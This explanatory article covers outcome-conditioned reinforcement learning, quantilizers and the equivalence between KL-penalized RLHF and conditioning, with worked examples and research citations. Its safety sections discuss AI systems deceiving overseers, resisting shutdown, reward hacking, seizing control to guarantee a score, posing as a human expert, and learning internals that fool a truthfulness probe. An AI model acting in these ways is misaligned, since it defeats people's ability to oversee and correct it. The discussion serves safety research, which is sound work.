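# Can conditioning on good outcomes safely replace reward maximization when chance or an opponent affects the result?

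## How a model is made to act by asking for an outcome

Outcome conditioning trains a decision-making system from records of past behaviour. Engineers collect recordings of, for example, a person driving, a program playing a video game, or an old controller running a robot, and note how well each one turned out. They then train a model to predict what the actor did, given the situation and the result that followed. To use the model, they give it a good result as though that result were already certain, and carry out the action it predicts. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time to earn a numerical reward. Unlike the usual methods in that branch, it does not search for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

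Researchers disagree about the benefits of replacing reward maximization with conditioning on good outcomes. Some think conditioning is safer, because a model that imitates recorded behaviour should stay near behaviour that people have already seen. Others answer that asking for the best outcomes is still maximization, or that the model will copy gambles that happened to succeed and moves that won because the opponent happened to play badly. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the model learns to predict.

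### Policies, returns and maximization

The standard description of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (situations) s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s, and a numerical reward r at each step. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. In an episode with rewards 0, 2, −1 and 3, the return is 4, and the returns-to-go at the four steps are 4, 4, 2 and 3.

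Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual goal: choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where the average runs over the policy's own random choices and over those of the environment. This is reward maximization. Policy-gradient methods pursue it by running the policy and shifting probability toward actions that preceded higher returns. Value-based methods estimate the expected return after each action and pick the action with the highest estimate.

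Both get harder in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try new actions. The estimate for an action that rarely appears in the records can be far too high, and a procedure that picks the highest estimate will repeatedly choose such overestimated actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock over 20 periods. A value-based learner with no protection against this error earned 24.7% of the best achievable return, while a model that copied the recorded pricing earned 96.8%. The records came from a sensible pricing rule, which favored copying, but the gap explains why people look for methods that stay close to the data.

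### From records to a request

Plain copying is limited because it reproduces the bad episodes along with the good. Outcome conditioning adds one input, the outcome, to overcome this limit.

1. Collect episodes of some behaviour policy acting. This policy can be a person, a program or a mixture of several, and it need not be good.
2. Go back through every episode and label each step with its return-to-go.
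3. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the label.
4. At run time, choose a target return, give it to the model with the current state, and carry out the action that comes out.
5. Subtract each reward from the target as it arrives, and repeat with the new state and the reduced target until the episode ends.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train image classifiers. It adjusts the model to lower −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ), where zₜ is the label at time step t. This formula gives no extra weight to high returns, so the preference for success enters only in step 4, when somebody chooses the number to request. The subtraction in step 5 keeps the request in the same units as the labels. For example, after a request for 10 and a reward of 4, the remaining request is 6.

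The labels make every record useful. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) point out in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that an action from a mediocre episode is a poor example of how to do well but a good example of how to get a mediocre return. A model that has learned from all the records amounts to a family of policies, one for each target, which is how *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal.

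### Origins

Labelling experience in hindsight goes back at least to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, which used goals to reach instead of returns. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) used the desired reward as an input and the action as the output, whereas conventional methods predict rewards from actions. His commands also included a deadline, in the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any two moments in a recording yield such a command, so a recording of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples.

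Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned this into a working algorithm in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their toy example shows why the deadline matters. From the starting state, action a₁ earns 2 and leads to a state where the only available action earns −1, for a total of 1 over two steps. Action a₂ earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent should therefore choose a₂ when asked for a total of 1 in one step, and a₁ when asked for the same total in two steps.

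The full algorithm starts from random episodes, trains on the best ones so far, issues slightly more ambitious commands, and adds the results to its records. On four simulated tasks, with 20 runs each, it did clearly better than two standard methods on one task and matched or beat its rivals on a swimming robot. It trailed one of two rivals at landing a spacecraft and learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the others. A trained spacecraft agent did follow its commands, with a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained return across a range of requests.

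Kumar and colleagues developed nearly the same algorithm in the same month, in a different way. They found that labelling actions with their advantage (how much better an action turned out than the average from that state) worked better than labelling them with raw returns. They reported that their results were still significantly worse than those of the best reinforcement learning methods.

Both 2019 algorithms gathered new experience during training. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead used fixed records and a transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. They wrote each episode as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and trained the network to predict the next action from the last few dozen steps. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged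 74.7, compared with 63.9 for the leading value-based method and 46.4 for plain imitation. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The Decision Transformer was comparable to that value-based method on three of four games, but on Qbert it scored 15.4 against 104.2.

The transformer matters less than the outcome the model is asked for. According to Rawat, Emmons and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a small ordinary network that sees only the current state and the target, and matched the Decision Transformer on most of the robot data. This version is called RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Later variants changed what the model is conditioned on. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists example episodes, future states and learned descriptions of the task among the conditions used.

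How much the request adds over plain imitation depends on the records. In Rawat's pricing simulation, RvS reached 97.0% of the optimum, imitation 96.8%, and the Decision Transformer 96.3%. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost random, both conditioned models fell to about 86%, while imitation stayed at 95% or more. So requesting a high outcome can hurt performance when few records support it.

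### What a perfect model would learn

With unlimited data and a model that fits it exactly, the result of the training has a simple formula. Write μ(a | s) for the behaviour policy and z for the target. The probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s and then goes on to collect z can be split in two ways:

P(a | s, z) · P(z | s) = μ(a | s) · P(z | s, a).

Dividing by P(z | s) gives the ideal outcome-conditioned policy:

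π_z(a | s) = μ(a | s) · P(z | s, a) / P(z | s).

This is Bayes' rule, from which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) start their analysis in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The policy reweights the behaviour policy's action probabilities. An action becomes more likely if z followed it more often than z followed that state overall. An action that the behaviour policy never took stays at zero probability, whatever the target. P(z | s, a) includes every way z can come about after a, whether because a was a good choice, because of what the behaviour policy did later, or by chance.

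The formula works well when chance plays no part. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with shortest paths on a graph, learned only from random walks, and a small example can be worked by hand. Suppose a wanderer starts at A and wants to reach G, and each road travelled gives a reward of −1. Roads lead from A to B and C, from B to G and C, from C to D, and from D to G. At A the wanderer takes the road to B 30% of the time, and at B the wanderer takes the road to G 10% of the time.

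| Route | Return | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–G | −2 | 3% |
| A–C–D–G | −3 | 70% |
| A–B–C–D–G | −4 | 27% |

Plain imitation would reproduce these shares, for an average return of −3.24. If we instead request a return of −2, the formula gives the road from A to B a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.03 = 1. The traveller takes that road and receives −1, which leaves a target of −1. At B, the road to G gets a probability of 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. The traveller therefore always takes the best route, which the wanderer found in 3 episodes out of 100. A request for −4 produces the longest detour just as reliably. No route from A returns −1, so requesting it makes the denominator zero. A neural network would still output some action, but the data do not determine which.

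Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that the ideal policy is optimal if the consequences of every action are certain, the target equals the best achievable return, and that return has positive probability in the data from every starting state. This is because, as in the example, every action the formula allows has at least one recorded continuation that collects exactly the remaining target. The reduced target therefore stays achievable after each step, and the policy has collected the full target by the end. The result still holds if the starting state is random.

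The condition on the data is demanding because the best return has to occur within single episodes. If one episode has a good first half and another has a good second half, a value-based learner can combine them, which the literature calls stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning in general cannot do this. They also construct a four-state environment, again without chance, in which return conditioning needs on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes to learn to prefer the better first action, where H is the number of steps, or about ten billion episodes for 20 steps.

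### Three ways to ask for success

Someone has to choose the target return, usually without knowing the best achievable one. The simplest choice is a fixed number, such as Murphy's example of the highest return in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues used the average return of the best recent episodes and, while exploring, added up to one standard deviation. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), practitioners generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum to push the model toward its better behaviour. The formula doesn't define an action for an impossible return, so any benefit comes from how the network extrapolates, which Rawat notes is not constrained by training.

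Conditioning on a top percentile of returns avoids asking for an impossible return. Chen and colleagues ranked their data by episode return, kept the top X%, and trained a plain imitation model on those episodes. This changes the condition in the formula from "the return equals z" to "the return is at least this high". On one set of recordings from a simulated running robot, imitating everything scored 4.3, imitating the top 10% scored 40.8, and the Decision Transformer scored 36.6. They used the percentile method as a diagnostic and did not recommend it for practice, since finding the right X takes trials in the real environment. The method is closely related to the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a base policy's behaviour.

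The last option keeps every episode but weights it by the exponential of its return. Kumar and colleagues derive the weighting from a constrained problem: raise the expected return as far as possible while the distribution of episodes stays within a fixed KL divergence of the recorded one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. The solution is

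p*(τ) ∝ p_μ(τ) · exp(Z(τ)/β),

where τ is an episode, Z(τ) its return, p_μ its probability under the behaviour policy, and β a number that sets how steep the preference is. A large β leaves the records almost as they were. Kumar and colleagues then split this solution into two parts. Among episodes with the same return, the relative probabilities do not change at all; only the distribution of returns tilts upward. Exponential weighting therefore amounts to training an ordinary outcome-conditioned model and drawing its target at random, with high targets favoured. Their practical version draws targets from a bell curve that follows the better returns seen so far.

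On the wanderer's roads, the three requests lead the model to take the short route at different rates. With a fixed target of −2, the model takes it every time. When imitating the best tenth of episodes, the model takes it 30% of the time, because only 3 of every 10 retained episodes used it. With exponential weighting, the model takes it about 9% of the time when β = 1 and about 86% when β = 0.2.

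### Chance, opponents and safety

In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different results. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an environment nearly deterministic if, for every state and action, one particular reward and next state occur with probability at least 1 − ε. When ε is above zero, a high return in the records may reflect luck, and asking for a high return can lead the model to prefer a gamble that happened to succeed over a steady choice with a better average return. The method's inventors recognised this problem early. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that in such environments their training data show only how a command can succeed, not how best to fulfil it, and Schmidhuber's first report had already proposed using expected rewards as labels instead of observed ones.

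An adversarial environment contains an opponent who gains when the policy fails. If the opponent's habits are fixed, they can be treated mathematically as chance and included in P(s′ | s, a). If the opponent can change after the policy is in place, however, the records describe only past opponents. The relevant quantity is then the worst-case return, the lowest J(π) that any admissible opponent can force. For example, a move that won every recorded game against beginners can have a very low worst-case return.

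"Safely" can mean several things, and a method may be safe in one sense but not in another. The weakest requirement is a good average return in the environment where the policy will run. A stricter one is avoiding disasters, which an average can hide. A controller that performs very well in 999 runs and destroys the machine in the thousandth may still have the highest J(π). A third concern is the reward itself, which in practice is often a proxy score, a measurable rating that stands in for what people want and can be wrong. A policy exploits a faulty score when it earns high marks through the score's errors. Such a policy can look excellent both on average and in the worst case when judged by that same score.

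## The case that conditioning is safer than maximizing

Conditioning may be safer than maximizing because it imitates high-scoring records, so it should reproduce things that somebody has already done. Maximizing a proxy score, by contrast, favours any behaviour that exploits the score's errors.

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. If an engineer adjusts an image until a cat-recognition program gives it the highest possible score, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that doesn't look like a cat. If the engineer instead asks for an image captioned "cat" from a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, the result is an ordinary picture of a cat. Marks wants an agent that acts in the world to likewise produce results that score well and still look normal.

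### Staying close to what people did

Marks sees three advantages in training an agent on recordings of people and then conditioning it on a high reward. First, the agent does not act while it is learning, so it cannot cause damage by trial and error. Any method that learns from fixed records shares this advantage.

Second, the recordings reflect values that the reward leaves out. If the people in them never knock over vases, a model of their behaviour will rarely do so, even if the reward has no term for vases. An agent that maximizes the same reward has no reason to walk around a vase in its way.

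Third, novel behaviour becomes rarer. This rules out some improvements, such as a better way to play a video game. It also makes the agent less likely to deceive its overseers, resist being turned off, or earn reward in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking).

The ideal outcome-conditioned policy never does anything absent from the records, but a trained network only approximates it. One commenter on Marks's essay objected that an agent might drift too close to a vase by accident. Since people avoid such positions, the records would contain no examples of what to do there, and the agent might behave wildly. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain a problem. He offered weak evidence that failures would be mild, pointing out that the image generator DALL-E 2 still produced normal-looking pictures when users typed gibberish.

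The same commenter suggested that an agent aiming for a particular score might seize control of its surroundings to guarantee exactly that score. Marks replied that this describes a different kind of agent, one trained to make a return of R as likely as possible. An outcome-conditioned policy learns to imitate past episodes that ended with R, and if none of those involved seizing control, its training does not favour doing so.

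Marks is cautious and describes his reasons as something between argument sketches and attempts to justify an intuition. He expects such agents to do no better than the best humans in their data. Adding the agent's own episodes to the data could raise that limit, but over enough rounds it could also make reward hacking look normal. The method also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if not very well, which is plausible for running a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid. Harmful behaviour may also differ only slightly from desirable behaviour, so a policy could stay close to the data and still do harm.

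### Variety and ordinary targets

Other arguments for conditioning concern language models. Developers often train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Conditioning instead puts each text's rating in front of it as a label, so that a user can request a highly rated text.

Conditioning should preserve more variety than maximization. When one good answer scores slightly higher than another, maximization favours the higher one. A conditioned model is trained to reproduce the whole mix of answers that received the requested rating, which helps a user who wants several suggestions. There is little evidence for this advantage. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated samples, also tended to repeat the same few answers, although OpenAI released few details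 of its training.

Conditioning also lets the user request a rating that is high but ordinary. The highest ratings may go to answers that exploit the raters' biases, for example by flattering them. A rating that good human answers regularly receive is more likely to come from a good answer. Some exploitation remains, and it grows as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Conditioning tends to perform worse, because predicting the full range of human answers is harder than finding one that scores well. That variety matters less for an agent that acts in the physical world than for one that writes text.

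Marks ranks the ways of requesting success on similar grounds. He prefers a high percentile of past returns, and worries about weighting episodes by the exponential of their return, because a large enough reward can then outweigh any improbability. With β = 1, for example, an episode whose return is 20 points higher than another's receives about 485 million times as much extra weight, so an episode that occurs once in a million could dominate the result.

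### The 1/q bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a more exact form of the idea of choosing from a top percentile. Its base distribution could describe how likely a person is to take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. A maximizer might do this if its score counted only cancer cases, but a quantilizer with this base distribution is less likely to, because people would almost never do it.

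The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. A quantilizer discards all but the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution and scales up what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Write μ(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) for any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ μ(a) c(a).

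The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or can measure it.

Let q be the probability that the behaviour policy achieves the requested outcome. Conditioning on that outcome removes every episode without it and makes each remaining episode 1/q times as likely. The KL divergence from the behaviour policy is the average log of this ratio, so it equals ln(1/q).

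If q = 0.01, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An act that occurs in one episode in a million before conditioning then occurs in at most one in ten thousand after it. The act reaches this limit only if it always leads to the requested outcome. If the act is unrelated to the outcome, its probability doesn't change. A maximizer has no such limit and takes the act every time if that gives the highest score.

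q depends on the exact request. In a game with many possible scores, 1 in 100 episodes may score at least 400, while only 1 in 100,000 scores exactly 412. Requesting 400 or more gives a factor of at most 100, but requesting exactly 412 gives a factor of 100,000. This is a reason to request a percentile rather than an exact score.

No other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's proof that if a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the data, the policy breaks the bound for some possible cost concentrated on that action. Carey adds that many methods that combine imitation with maximization do much worse. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum of a reward term and an imitation term may pick one that was extremely rare in the data. That action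 could have an enormous hidden cost that had little effect on the average cost in the data.

### Why the bound survives many steps

An agent usually chooses one action at a time, so small changes at each step could add up to a large change overall. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, choosing from the top 10% of actions every time, each choice becomes up to 10 times as likely, and the whole sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Another commenter on Marks's essay pointed out that a series of actions that each look human can amount to a long-term plan that no human would follow.

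Outcome conditioning avoids this problem when chance plays no part. At each step, the Bayes' rule formula reweights an action by the ratio

P(z | s, a) / P(z | s),

where z is the return still to come. Without chance, action a leads to one known reward r and one known next state s′. The probability of collecting z after taking a in s is therefore the same as the probability of collecting z − r from s′. The top of each ratio equals the bottom of the next, and when we multiply the ratios they cancel:

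[P(z₂ | s₂) / P(z₁ | s₁)] × [P(z₃ | s₃) / P(z₂ | s₂)] × … × [1 / P(z_H | s_H)] = 1 / P(z₁ | s₁).

This product telescopes, leaving only the final probability divided by the initial one. The final probability is 1 if the episode hits the target and 0 if it misses. The factor for a whole episode that hits the target is therefore 1/q, where q is the probability of the requested return at the start, regardless of the number of steps.

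In the example of the wanderer travelling from A to G, the short route through B made up 3% of episodes, and the wanderer at B took the road to G 10% of the time. When we request the short route, the road from A to B becomes 0.1/0.03 ≈ 3.3 times as likely, and the road from B to G becomes 1/0.1 = 10 times as likely. When we multiply these ratios, the 0.1s cancel, leaving 1/0.03, or about 33.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that conditioning achieves the requested return, and the same step limits how far the policy can move from the data. They extend the argument to requests for a return at or above a threshold, where the policy must also take as input the reward collected so far, since this determines how much more is needed. q can also differ between starting states. If only one episode in a thousand reaches the threshold from a difficult start, the factor for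 episodes beginning there is 1,000, even if the threshold marks the top 1% overall. When actions have uncertain results, the terms no longer cancel and the bound can fail.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead builds the limit into the choice of policy. It assumes that the unknown cost is a penalty added to the reward at each step, and shows that a computer can then find the right policy efficiently. The assumption excludes costs that arise only from a combination of actions that would each be harmless alone.

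### Setting q by the reliability of the score

A smaller q gives a higher score and a weaker guarantee, so a designer needs a way to choose q. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, relates the choice to the accuracy of the proxy score. Suppose the score differs from the true value by at most k on average over ordinary behaviour. By the 1/q bound, the average error after selection is at most k/q. The selected actions' average true value is therefore at least their average score minus k/q. Taylor shows that if the true value is as unfavourable as this information allows, the best policy is a quantilizer for some q.

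In this example, a task's score and true value both run from 0 to 1, and the average error on ordinary behaviour is 0.01. The average scores in this table are invented.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 | none |

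Keeping the top 10% gives the highest guaranteed true value here. Keeping a smaller share raises the score but lowers that guarantee.

A later proposal turns this idea into a procedure. The designer trains a model to predict the true value of ordinary behaviour, along with its uncertainty, then tests the predictions on examples held back from training to get an upper limit on the average prediction error. The designer then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among all the true values that this limit allows. This policy is often exactly a quantilizer. In some cases it also drops the highest-scoring options, because their estimates are too uncertain to trust.

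This approach is attractive because q comes from a measurement, and a more reliable score automatically permits harder selection. But the held-back examples must come from the same source as the behaviour the agent will imitate, and the measured limit has to be fairly tight. Limits derived from theory alone are often loose. For one program that reads handwritten digits, such a limit put the error rate below about 16%, though the true rate was about 1.8%. An overestimate of that size would require q to be about nine times larger to get the same guarantee. Designers would also be tempted to select a little harder than the calculation allows, because each small step would seem to do little extra damage.

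### Rare disasters in the data

The 1/q bound compares the new policy with the old one, so it gives little assurance of safety if the old one was dangerous. Suppose a disaster occurs in one recorded episode in a million, and conditioning raises this to one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 1% to about 63%. More common misbehaviour can become certain. If drivers run red lights in 1% of recorded deliveries, and those are the fastest 1%, a policy asked for a delivery in the fastest 1% will always run red lights. This is within the bound, because q is 1% and the behaviour has become exactly 100 times as likely.

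Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this problem cancels most of the benefit. Suppose someone asks a language model for research plans and keeps only the best of many samples. Mild selection gives the plan of a capable biologist. Harder selection might give the plan of a biologist more capable than any now alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

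A commenter replied that the relevant comparison is with other ways of getting the same results. A quantilizer should be safer than a maximizer if the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light selection. The commenter was more worried that the training data might not be safe to begin with.

The bound on harm also leaves out hidden benefits. Carey divides an action's true value into its score and a part the score misses, which can be good or bad. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do hidden harm worth −1,000, another 1% do hidden good worth +1,000, and the rest have no hidden effect. These effects average zero, so the records look harmless. But if the harmful actions have the highest scores, selecting the top 1% gives an average hidden value of −1,000. Carey shows that a quantilizer has a guarantee only if the hidden benefit has an upper limit, because otherwise large benefits can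 conceal equally large harms in the average. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If only the harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximization.

These results apply to a policy that follows the base distribution exactly, but a real system learns an approximate model from a finite set of records. Ten thousand recordings will probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million act. The probability the model gives to such an act then depends on how the network generalizes, and multiplying that probability by 1/q does not correct any error in it.

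Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) lists the conditions a real task must meet for quantilizing to be worthwhile. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough. The people providing the data must have expressed everything important either in the score or in their own behaviour. The system must not make very large, unmeasured benefits less frequent, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. Carey considers it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions. For a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions can have vast good or bad effects, he thinks it is more realistic to assume that hidden effects are unlimited. Under that assumption, only imitation has a guarantee.

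## The case that conditioning is maximization in another form

The maximizer in the comparisons with quantilizers has no incentive to stay near recorded behaviour, but developers of language models seldom train that kind of maximizer. In standard RLHF, they train a base model to maximize expected reward minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original base model. Critics of the case for conditioning point out that this penalized maximization has the same solution as a form of conditioning, as long as the model itself produces everything that happens in an episode.

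### Deriving the equivalence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider reward maximization without a penalty. If one text earns the highest reward, the best policy produces that text every time, because any other text lowers the average reward. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. They cite work on translation, summarization and story generation in which training for reward made the output less fluent or less varied.

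With the penalty, the developer maximizes

J_β(p) = E_p[Z(τ)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_μ).

Here p is the new policy's probability distribution over whole episodes τ, p_μ is the behaviour policy's distribution, and Z(τ) is the return of episode τ. For a language model, an episode is a complete text, the return is the text's reward, and the behaviour policy is the base model. The penalty weight β sets how much extra return is needed to offset a given departure from p_μ.

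To find the best p, take the exponential weighting that Kumar and colleagues derived for recorded episodes:

p*(τ) = p_μ(τ) · exp(Z(τ)/β) / N.

N is the average of exp(Z/β) under the behaviour policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the return gives

Z(τ) = β · [log p*(τ) − log p_μ(τ) + log N].

Putting this into the objective cancels the p_μ terms and leaves

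J_β(p) = β log N − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The policy doesn't affect N, and a KL divergence is at its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is p* itself. Marks gives a short proof of this in an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for an agent's whole trajectories.

We can check this with the wanderer travelling from A to G. The short route earns −2 and made up 3% of episodes, and the other two routes earn −3 and −4. With β = 1, three policies compare as follows.

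| Policy | Average return | KL divergence | Return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the wanderer | −3.24 | 0 | −3.24 |
| Exponential weighting | −3.02 | 0.11 | −3.13 |
| Always take the short route | −2.00 | 3.51 | −5.51 |

Always taking the short route gives the best return, but the penalty for departing so far from the records outweighs the gain. If β falls to 0.2, that policy's total rises to −2.70, still slightly worse than the −2.67 from exponential weighting.

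### Why this counts as conditioning

Bayes' rule produces the same p*. Suppose that no return is above zero. (If some are, subtracting the highest possible return from all of them changes nothing, because N absorbs the difference.) Now imagine an inspector who passes each episode with probability exp(Z/β). An episode with a return of zero always passes, and one whose return is lower by β passes 37% of the time. The probability of an episode, given that it passed, is

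P(τ | pass) = p_μ(τ) · exp(Z(τ)/β) / P(pass) = p*(τ).

So a developer could get the penalized maximizer's behaviour without any reinforcement learning, by sampling from the base model and discarding whatever the inspector rejects. In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and maximizing it with β = 1 yields the base model's texts, conditional on their being inoffensive.

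Conditioning on success fits the same scheme. If every successful episode gets a reward of zero and every failure a reward of minus infinity, p* removes the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions, which is exactly what conditioning on success does. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. Of all the policies that always succeed, p* has the smallest KL divergence from the behaviour policy, so conditioning on success also solves a maximization problem.

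β corresponds to the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update of the base model, and a weak one as treating the reward almost as absolute truth.

### Paying for reward in KL divergence

Conditioning and maximization both raise the average return by moving away from the behaviour policy, so we can compare their gains at the same KL divergence. Suppose that returns in the records are normally distributed. Keeping only the top 1% of episodes gives a divergence of 4.6 nats and raises the average return by 2.67 standard deviations. Maximization, which weights episodes exponentially by return, raises it by 3.03 standard deviations at the same divergence, because the resulting distribution, p*, has the highest average return of any distribution at that divergence.

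Keeping a top percentile and exponential weighting differ more at the extremes. Keeping the top 1% makes no episode more than 100 times as likely, which is the 1/q bound. At the same KL divergence, exponential weighting makes an episode five standard deviations above the average about 39,000 times as likely. Because KL divergence is an average, limiting it does not stop a few rare episodes from becoming far more common. This favours requesting a percentile over exponential weighting, but the difference comes from how episodes are chosen and would remain if a developer used reinforcement learning to reach either distribution.

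Marks, who argues for conditioning, accepts much of this. He proposes an experiment in which a model learns to write summaries that a fixed, imperfect program rates. He expects exponential weighting to overfit to that program about as much as KL-penalized reinforcement learning would.

The explicit KL penalty may also matter less than how far training moves the model from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, using the penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model reaches a chosen KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, models trained with the penalty earned more proxy reward but no more true reward.

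### The argument over agents and predictors

Some defenders of conditioning accept the algebra but think the two kinds of training produce different kinds of system. In their view, RLHF trains something like an agent that steers a text toward endings it prefers, while conditioning trains a predictor of what people would write. Critics reply that both networks take the text so far and output a probability for every possible next word, and that the user can sample from those probabilities in the same ways. Ordinary language-model training is itself imitation learning from text on the internet. If imitating goal-directed people can also produce goal-directed behaviour, calling only the RLHF system an agent doesn't show that the two differ in kind.

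One defender answered that a model's output numbers should be called probabilities only when training rewards accurate prediction, and that after RLHF they mix how likely a word is with how much the raters would like it. The equivalence weakens this answer, because an ideal penalized model's outputs are still the probabilities of the base model's texts given that the inspector passed them.

A better argument for the defenders is that two models can behave identically but differ internally. Suppose developers train one model with a reward from a probe, a tool that reads the network's internal activity for signs of truthfulness, and then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs perfectly. The first may have learned internal patterns that fool the probe, but training gave the second no reward for doing so. The proof covers only the probabilities of episodes, so it cannot rule out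 this difference. Critics doubt that such differences favour conditioning in general. Developers know that they trained one network for accurate prediction and the other for reward, but not what either network is internally trying to achieve, if anything.

Critics also question whether a conditioned model would be any less goal-directed. The outputs people rate highest will probably read like the work of a capable writer pursuing a goal. A model conditioned to imitate those outputs would pick up the same goal-directedness about as readily as one trained by reinforcement.

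An enthusiastic defender of conditioning concedes that the danger comes from the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them.

A researcher who led some of OpenAI's early work on RLHF thought it was probably false that RLHF is less safe than imitation or conditioning when the models are equally useful. The researcher was uncertain, expected the differences to be small, and wanted experiments to settle the matter. Equal usefulness matters because a maximizer with a weak penalty, which may well be more dangerous than a model asked for slightly above-average results, has also moved much further from its base. In the discussion that followed, a sceptic granted that pure imitation is less likely to produce harmful novelties. Asking for very rare outcomes loses part of that advantage, because the model then reproduces the most unusual things the demonstrators did.

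Korbak and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. They argue that RLHF works because of the KL term, not the maximization. Without that term, reinforcement learning makes language models degenerate, while methods that move a model toward a chosen distribution without reinforcement learning work well. On this reading, developers who use RLHF have been conditioning their models. The disagreement is about which description is more useful, and the ideal policy is p* under both.

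Real training only approximates p*, and the two methods err in different ways. Penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(p ‖ p*), an average over the model's own outputs. This heavily penalizes outputs that p* would almost never contain, but may only lightly penalize a model for leaving out some good answers. Supervised learning minimizes KL(p* ‖ p), an average over the target examples. This heavily penalizes leaving any of them out, but is more tolerant of outputs the target would not produce. An imperfect conditioned model should therefore keep more variety, and an imperfect maximizer should produce unwanted outputs less often, but neither tendency makes one method safer in every case.

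### Where the equivalence stops

The proof ends by setting p equal to p*, which requires a policy that can produce p*. A language model writing a text alone can do this in principle, because it generates every word. A robot, a trader or a card player controls only part of what happens, and the environment determines the rest with odds the policy cannot change.

Consider a single choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 or −15 with equal probability. The gamble's average is −5. The behaviour policy picks each option half the time, and β = 1. Penalized maximization weights each option by the exponential of its average return:

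- sure reward: exp(1) ≈ 2.72
- gamble: exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067

It therefore gambles 0.0067 / (2.72 + 0.0067) ≈ 0.25% of the time. Exponential conditioning weights whole episodes, including the result of the gamble, and then imitates the actions in them. Each option's weight is now the average of the exponential:

- sure reward: exp(1) ≈ 2.72
- gamble: ½ · exp(5) + ½ · exp(−15) ≈ 74.2

The conditioned policy gambles 74.2 / (2.72 + 74.2) ≈ 96% of the time.

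After we subtract 5 from every return so that none is above zero, a winning gamble scores 0 and always passes the inspector. A losing gamble scores −20 and practically never passes, while the sure reward scores −4 and passes 1.8% of the time. About 500 of every 1,000 gambles pass, compared with about 18 of every 1,000 sure rewards, so nearly all passing episodes are gambles that happened to win.

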